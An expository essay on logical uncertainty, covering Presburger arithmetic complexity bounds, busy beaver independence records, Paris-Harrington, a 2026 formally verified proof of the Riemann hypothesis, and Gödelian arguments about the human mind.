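The statistician I. J. Good discussed degrees of belief in mathematical theorems in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone, and applied it to chess. The rules of chess fix the value of every position, and a program could in principle find it by searching all continuations. There are far too many continuations to search, so a player can only judge that White will probably win.

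Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, raised the problem in 1967 as a difficulty for his own theory. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it costs more than they could win. Savage wondered whether a better theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't show it.

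Ian Hacking replied in the same year with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. She may know A and "if A then B" and still be unsure of B until she makes the inference, so she can learn from a calculation much as she learns from an experiment. Gaifman's 2004 proposal continues this line of work with an agent that respects only the deductions inside a finite set of statements.

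All four explain logical uncertainty by limited resources. Demski, Garrabrant and other agent theorists also care about resources, but they give unsolvability a larger part. For them, the theorems of Gödel, Church and Rosser determine which requirements an agent's probabilities can meet together, no matter how fast its program runs.

### A solvable theory that still leaves agents uncertain

We can test the first view on a theory where nothing is unsolvable. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a decision procedure for the arithmetic of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, now called *Presburger arithmetic*. The procedure removes quantifiers one at a time. Take the statement that every number is even or odd:

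for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1.

1. "There is a y such that x = y + y" means that x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, and the other half means that it leaves remainder 1. So we can replace the part about y with a condition on x's remainder.
2. The truth of that condition depends only on the remainder, so it is enough to check x = 0 and x = 1. Both satisfy it, and the statement is true.

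Presburger showed that this always works if we allow comparisons and remainders, but the formulas can grow enormously along the way. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision procedure, not just this one, needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of n symbols, for every large enough n. If c were 1/10, for example, some statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is more than any physical computer could finish.

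The bound also applies to programs that give probabilities instead of answers. Every Presburger statement is provable or refutable, so a coherent P assigns each one probability 1 or 0. A program that outputs a number within 1/4 of P(A) for every statement A therefore decides the theory. An agent with limited computation that reasons in Presburger arithmetic will be uncertain or wrong about some statements, even though an algorithm can decide every one of them.

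Unsolvability is therefore not necessary for logical uncertainty. The two are still closely related, because the proof of the bound is a scaled-down halting argument. A Presburger statement of n symbols can describe a computation of up to 2^(2^(cn)) steps. This is long enough to describe the run of any faster decision procedure, so assuming that such a procedure exists leads to a contradiction.

### What unsolvability adds

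An agent that reasons in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, can calculate in advance the maximum number of steps it will need to decide a statement. In 1978 Derek Oppen showed that a known procedure finishes within a number of steps given by three stacked exponentials in the length of the statement. That limit is enormous, but the agent's uncertainty ends once it has run the procedure for that many steps. For a theory T that also has multiplication, no computable limit exists.

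For any finite set of questions, some finite budget is still enough. Let BB(n), the nth *busy beaver number*, be the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine on a blank tape for that many steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, it never would. But BB grows faster than every computable function, so no program can compute a large enough budget for every n.

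Unsolvability also means that logical uncertainty can't always be described as distance from what the agent would believe after unlimited thought. For a digit of pi or a chess position, those eventual beliefs are definite and a program can compute them. But searching T's proofs never settles the Rosser sentence R, and some completions of T contain R while others contain ¬R. An agent therefore has to choose a probability for R that isn't an estimate of any later result in T.

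Limited computation seems to account for nearly all the logical uncertainty that people and machines have, while unsolvability explains why no theory of that uncertainty can produce a computable ideal. Logical induction reflects both. Its traders have polynomial time limits, and its most useful guarantees concern statements that T can settle by calculations too long to finish in time. Because of unsolvability, there is no computable bound on how long its prices take to converge.

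### Undecidable statements in ordinary mathematics

Undecidable statements are common by a simple count, which matters because an agent could perhaps ignore them if they were rare. For any statement A, at least one of A and "R if and only if A" is undecidable in a consistent T. If T proves A, the second statement is equivalent in T to R, and if T refutes A, it is equivalent to ¬R. Every provable or refutable statement therefore has an undecidable counterpart that is only a fixed number of symbols longer. But nobody has a reason to ask about these counterparts, so the count is little evidence of how often an agent will meet undecidable questions.

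The first example from ordinary combinatorics came in 1977, 46 years after Gödel's theorem, when Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington considered a strengthening of Ramsey's theorem. Call a finite set of positive whole numbers *large* if it has at least as many elements as its smallest element. For example, {3, 7, 10, 15} is large, because it has four elements and the smallest is 3, but {5, 7, 10, 15} is not. The statement is that for all n, k and m there is an N such that, however we colour the n-element subsets of {1, …, N} with k colours, some large subset of {1, …, N} with at least m elements has all its n-element subsets in a single colour.

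The ordinary theorem, without the word "large", is provable in Peano arithmetic. The strengthened statement is true and provable in set theory, but Paris and Harrington showed that in Peano arithmetic it implies the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. For any particular n, k and m, Peano arithmetic can prove that a specific N works. It can't prove the general statement, because the smallest suitable N grows faster than any function that Peano arithmetic can prove is defined for every input.

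An agent that reasons in set theory has no trouble with this example. But set theory has undecidable statements of its own. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is about infinite sets, and running a program gives no evidence about it. Harvey Friedman has searched since the 1960s for natural statements of arithmetic that ZFC can't settle. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (May 2016), Aaronson described Friedman's examples as alien and far from anything he himself would have had independent reasons to think about.

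### The smallest machines that set theory cannot settle

Another way to gauge how common undecidable statements are is to look for the simplest program whose behaviour ZFC set theory can't determine. In his post, Aaronson announced the first reasonable bound on the size of such a program. His student Adam Yedidia had built a Turing machine with 7,918 states, soon reduced to 7,910. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever, although the machine does run forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent.

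Aaronson estimated that a Turing machine searching directly for a contradiction in ZFC would have needed millions of states. Yedidia instead encoded one of Friedman's statements. He also had the machine write a compact program onto its tape and interpret it, which cut the number of states roughly tenfold. Friedman has not published a proof of the result that this machine relies on.

Later machines do search directly for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Adding the axiom doesn't change which machines the theory can prove run forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records for the fewest states. Stefan O'Rear reached 1,919 states in May 2016 and later 748, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026, two of them found with the help of ChatGPT. The last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov on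 21 October, has 215 states. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever, and if ZF is also 1-consistent, it can't prove that the machine halts.

An even smaller machine, with 192 states, halts if and only if New Foundations, a set theory due to Willard Quine, is inconsistent. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that someone had found it with GPT-6 Astra on 16 November. The machine doesn't break the record for ZF, because ZF proves that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine runs forever. Peano arithmetic is weaker than New Foundations and can't prove this.

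Set theory can settle whether each machine with up to five states halts, and a computer-checked proof shows that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The smallest machine that ZF can't settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

Nobody has determined BB(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that doing so requires determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts, and that the machine's behaviour resembles the Collatz problem. In effect, the machine starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if at any point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

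Antihydra is a good example of logical uncertainty because we can estimate its chance of halting without proving anything. The machine halts if a score, which rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one, reaches −1. If evens and odds come up like coin flips, we can calculate the chance q that the score ever falls 1 below its present level. Half the time it falls at once, and half the time it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so q = 1/2 + q³/2, which gives q ≈ 0.618. From a score of 1,000, the chance of ever halting is about 0.618¹⁰⁰¹, or 10⁻²⁰⁹. An agent can therefore be almost certain that Antihydra runs forever while having no idea whether ZF can prove it.

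The records are less worrying for an agent than they may look. The 215-state machine encodes the question of whether ZF is consistent, and people had to work hard to make it that small. There are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ machines with 215 states, so an agent that picked one at random would almost certainly not pick this one, though other undecidable cases might be more common. We don't yet know for how many six-state or twenty-state machines set theory can't decide whether they halt.

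### The Riemann hypothesis was uncertain but not undecidable

Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was a stock example of a statement to which a mathematician might assign a probability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had widely assumed it was true for decades. There was much more uncertainty about a proof. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, as recently as July forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before it appeared they expected one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it appeared.

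Running a program could not have removed either uncertainty. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Pi-1 statement, and Yedidia built a 5,372-state machine that halts exactly if the hypothesis is false. He and Aaronson ran the machine for about a day and it didn't halt, but that was very weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. A machine built in the same way to test whether every perfect square is less than 5 took more than an hour to reach the first counterexample, 9.

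If the hypothesis had been false, T would have refuted it with a counterexample. So it was either provable or true but undecidable. A century and a half of failed attempts to prove it could not show which, because there is no computable limit on the length of proofs.

A day after Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the proof and its formal statement are correct. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

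Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker went through the whole exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Finding a proof had taken 167 years. The hypothesis was a theorem all that time, and a coherent agent would have given it probability 1 from the start. People were uncertain because they hadn't found the proof, which fits the limited-resources view. An agent that went through text strings in order of length would not have found it either, because the number of shorter strings has more than a hundred billion digits.

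Strictly speaking, the proof shows that the hypothesis is provable in Lean's theory. Sutherland found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but Lean's theory is somewhat stronger than ZFC. Number theory hardly ever needs the extra strength, so ZFC very probably proves the hypothesis too. A little logical uncertainty remains about whether it does, because the proof is 17 million lines long and nobody has read all of it.

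A statement can also be undecidable without being very uncertain. If ZF is 1-consistent, it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, yet most mathematicians are very confident that ZF is consistent.

### Whether human reasoners escape the limits

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind to be more than a machine. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, sets out the basic argument:

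1. Let S be the set of mathematical statements I accept, including the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and let S⁺ be everything that follows from S.
2. Suppose my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine. Then a program can list S⁺, so S⁺ has a Gödel sentence G that is true but doesn't follow from S.
3. But I can follow Gödel's argument and recognise that G holds. I therefore accept G, which puts it in S after all, and that is a contradiction.

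Hilary Putnam gave the standard objection to arguments of this kind in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if S⁺ is consistent, then G is true, and a machine that reasons in S⁺ can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, I need to know that everything I accept is consistent, and people are often wrong about this. Gottlob Frege was confident of the axioms he had based arithmetic on until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. To write down G, I would also need to know exactly which program my mind is equivalent to. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that I might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

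Schwarz objected in 2025 that Lucas assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. Schwarz supports this objection with a paradox about knowledge. He adds to arithmetic a predicate K, where K(⌜A⌝) means "I know A", and assumes K(⌜A⌝) → A, since nobody can know something false. By the diagonal lemma, some statement G is provably equivalent to ¬K(⌜G⌝).

1. If I know G, then G is true, and so I don't know G.
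2. Therefore I don't know G.
3. That is what G is equivalent to, so G is true.

I have proved G from premises that I seem to know, so I should know G. But the same premises imply that I don't. The paradox doesn't assume that the mind is a machine. Schwarz thinks the easiest way to resolve it is to deny that I can come to know G by following its proof. Lucas's argument needs essentially that step from following the proof to knowing G.

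Schwarz also gives a version for beliefs, which can be false. Suppose a program can list my mathematical beliefs, and they are consistent with Peano arithmetic. Let C be the arithmetical statement that no contradiction follows from them in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, C doesn't follow from my beliefs, so it can't be one of them. Schwarz concludes that I can't consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. He argues that this holds even if no program can list my beliefs, as long as I am aware of what I believe.

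In April 2026 a commenter named Alexander found a gap in this last step. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" is a claim about me, while C is a statement of arithmetic. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 could believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing C. Alexander also gave a rough argument that nobody believes C. I have finitely many arithmetical beliefs, and the obvious way to write C lists their code numbers. C's own code number would then be larger than any number in the list, so C can't be one of those beliefs. A more compact way of writing numbers might avoid this.

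Schwarz accepted that there was a gap, though he still suspected a real paradox. The remaining result is that C doesn't *follow* from my mathematical beliefs, which is Gödel's second theorem applied to a person. This is surprising, but it isn't a contradiction.

The paradox about knowledge survives this criticism, but Alexander doubted that it has much to do with knowledge. We can replace "I know A" with "A is true and the sky is blue". This also holds only of true statements, so the same reasoning gives a statement G that is true although "G is true and the sky is blue" is false, which implies that the sky isn't blue. The paradox may therefore come from the notion of truth that knowledge contains, as in the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". Schwarz agreed that this makes paradoxes about knowledge less surprising, and said it was one reason he was interested in belief.

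Putnam's objection doesn't depend on how any of these paradoxes are resolved, and it seems sufficient. People are confident that ZF is consistent because mathematicians have found no contradiction in a century of work and because the axioms seem to describe something. That confidence is a judgement of probability, and a program could make the same judgement from the same evidence.
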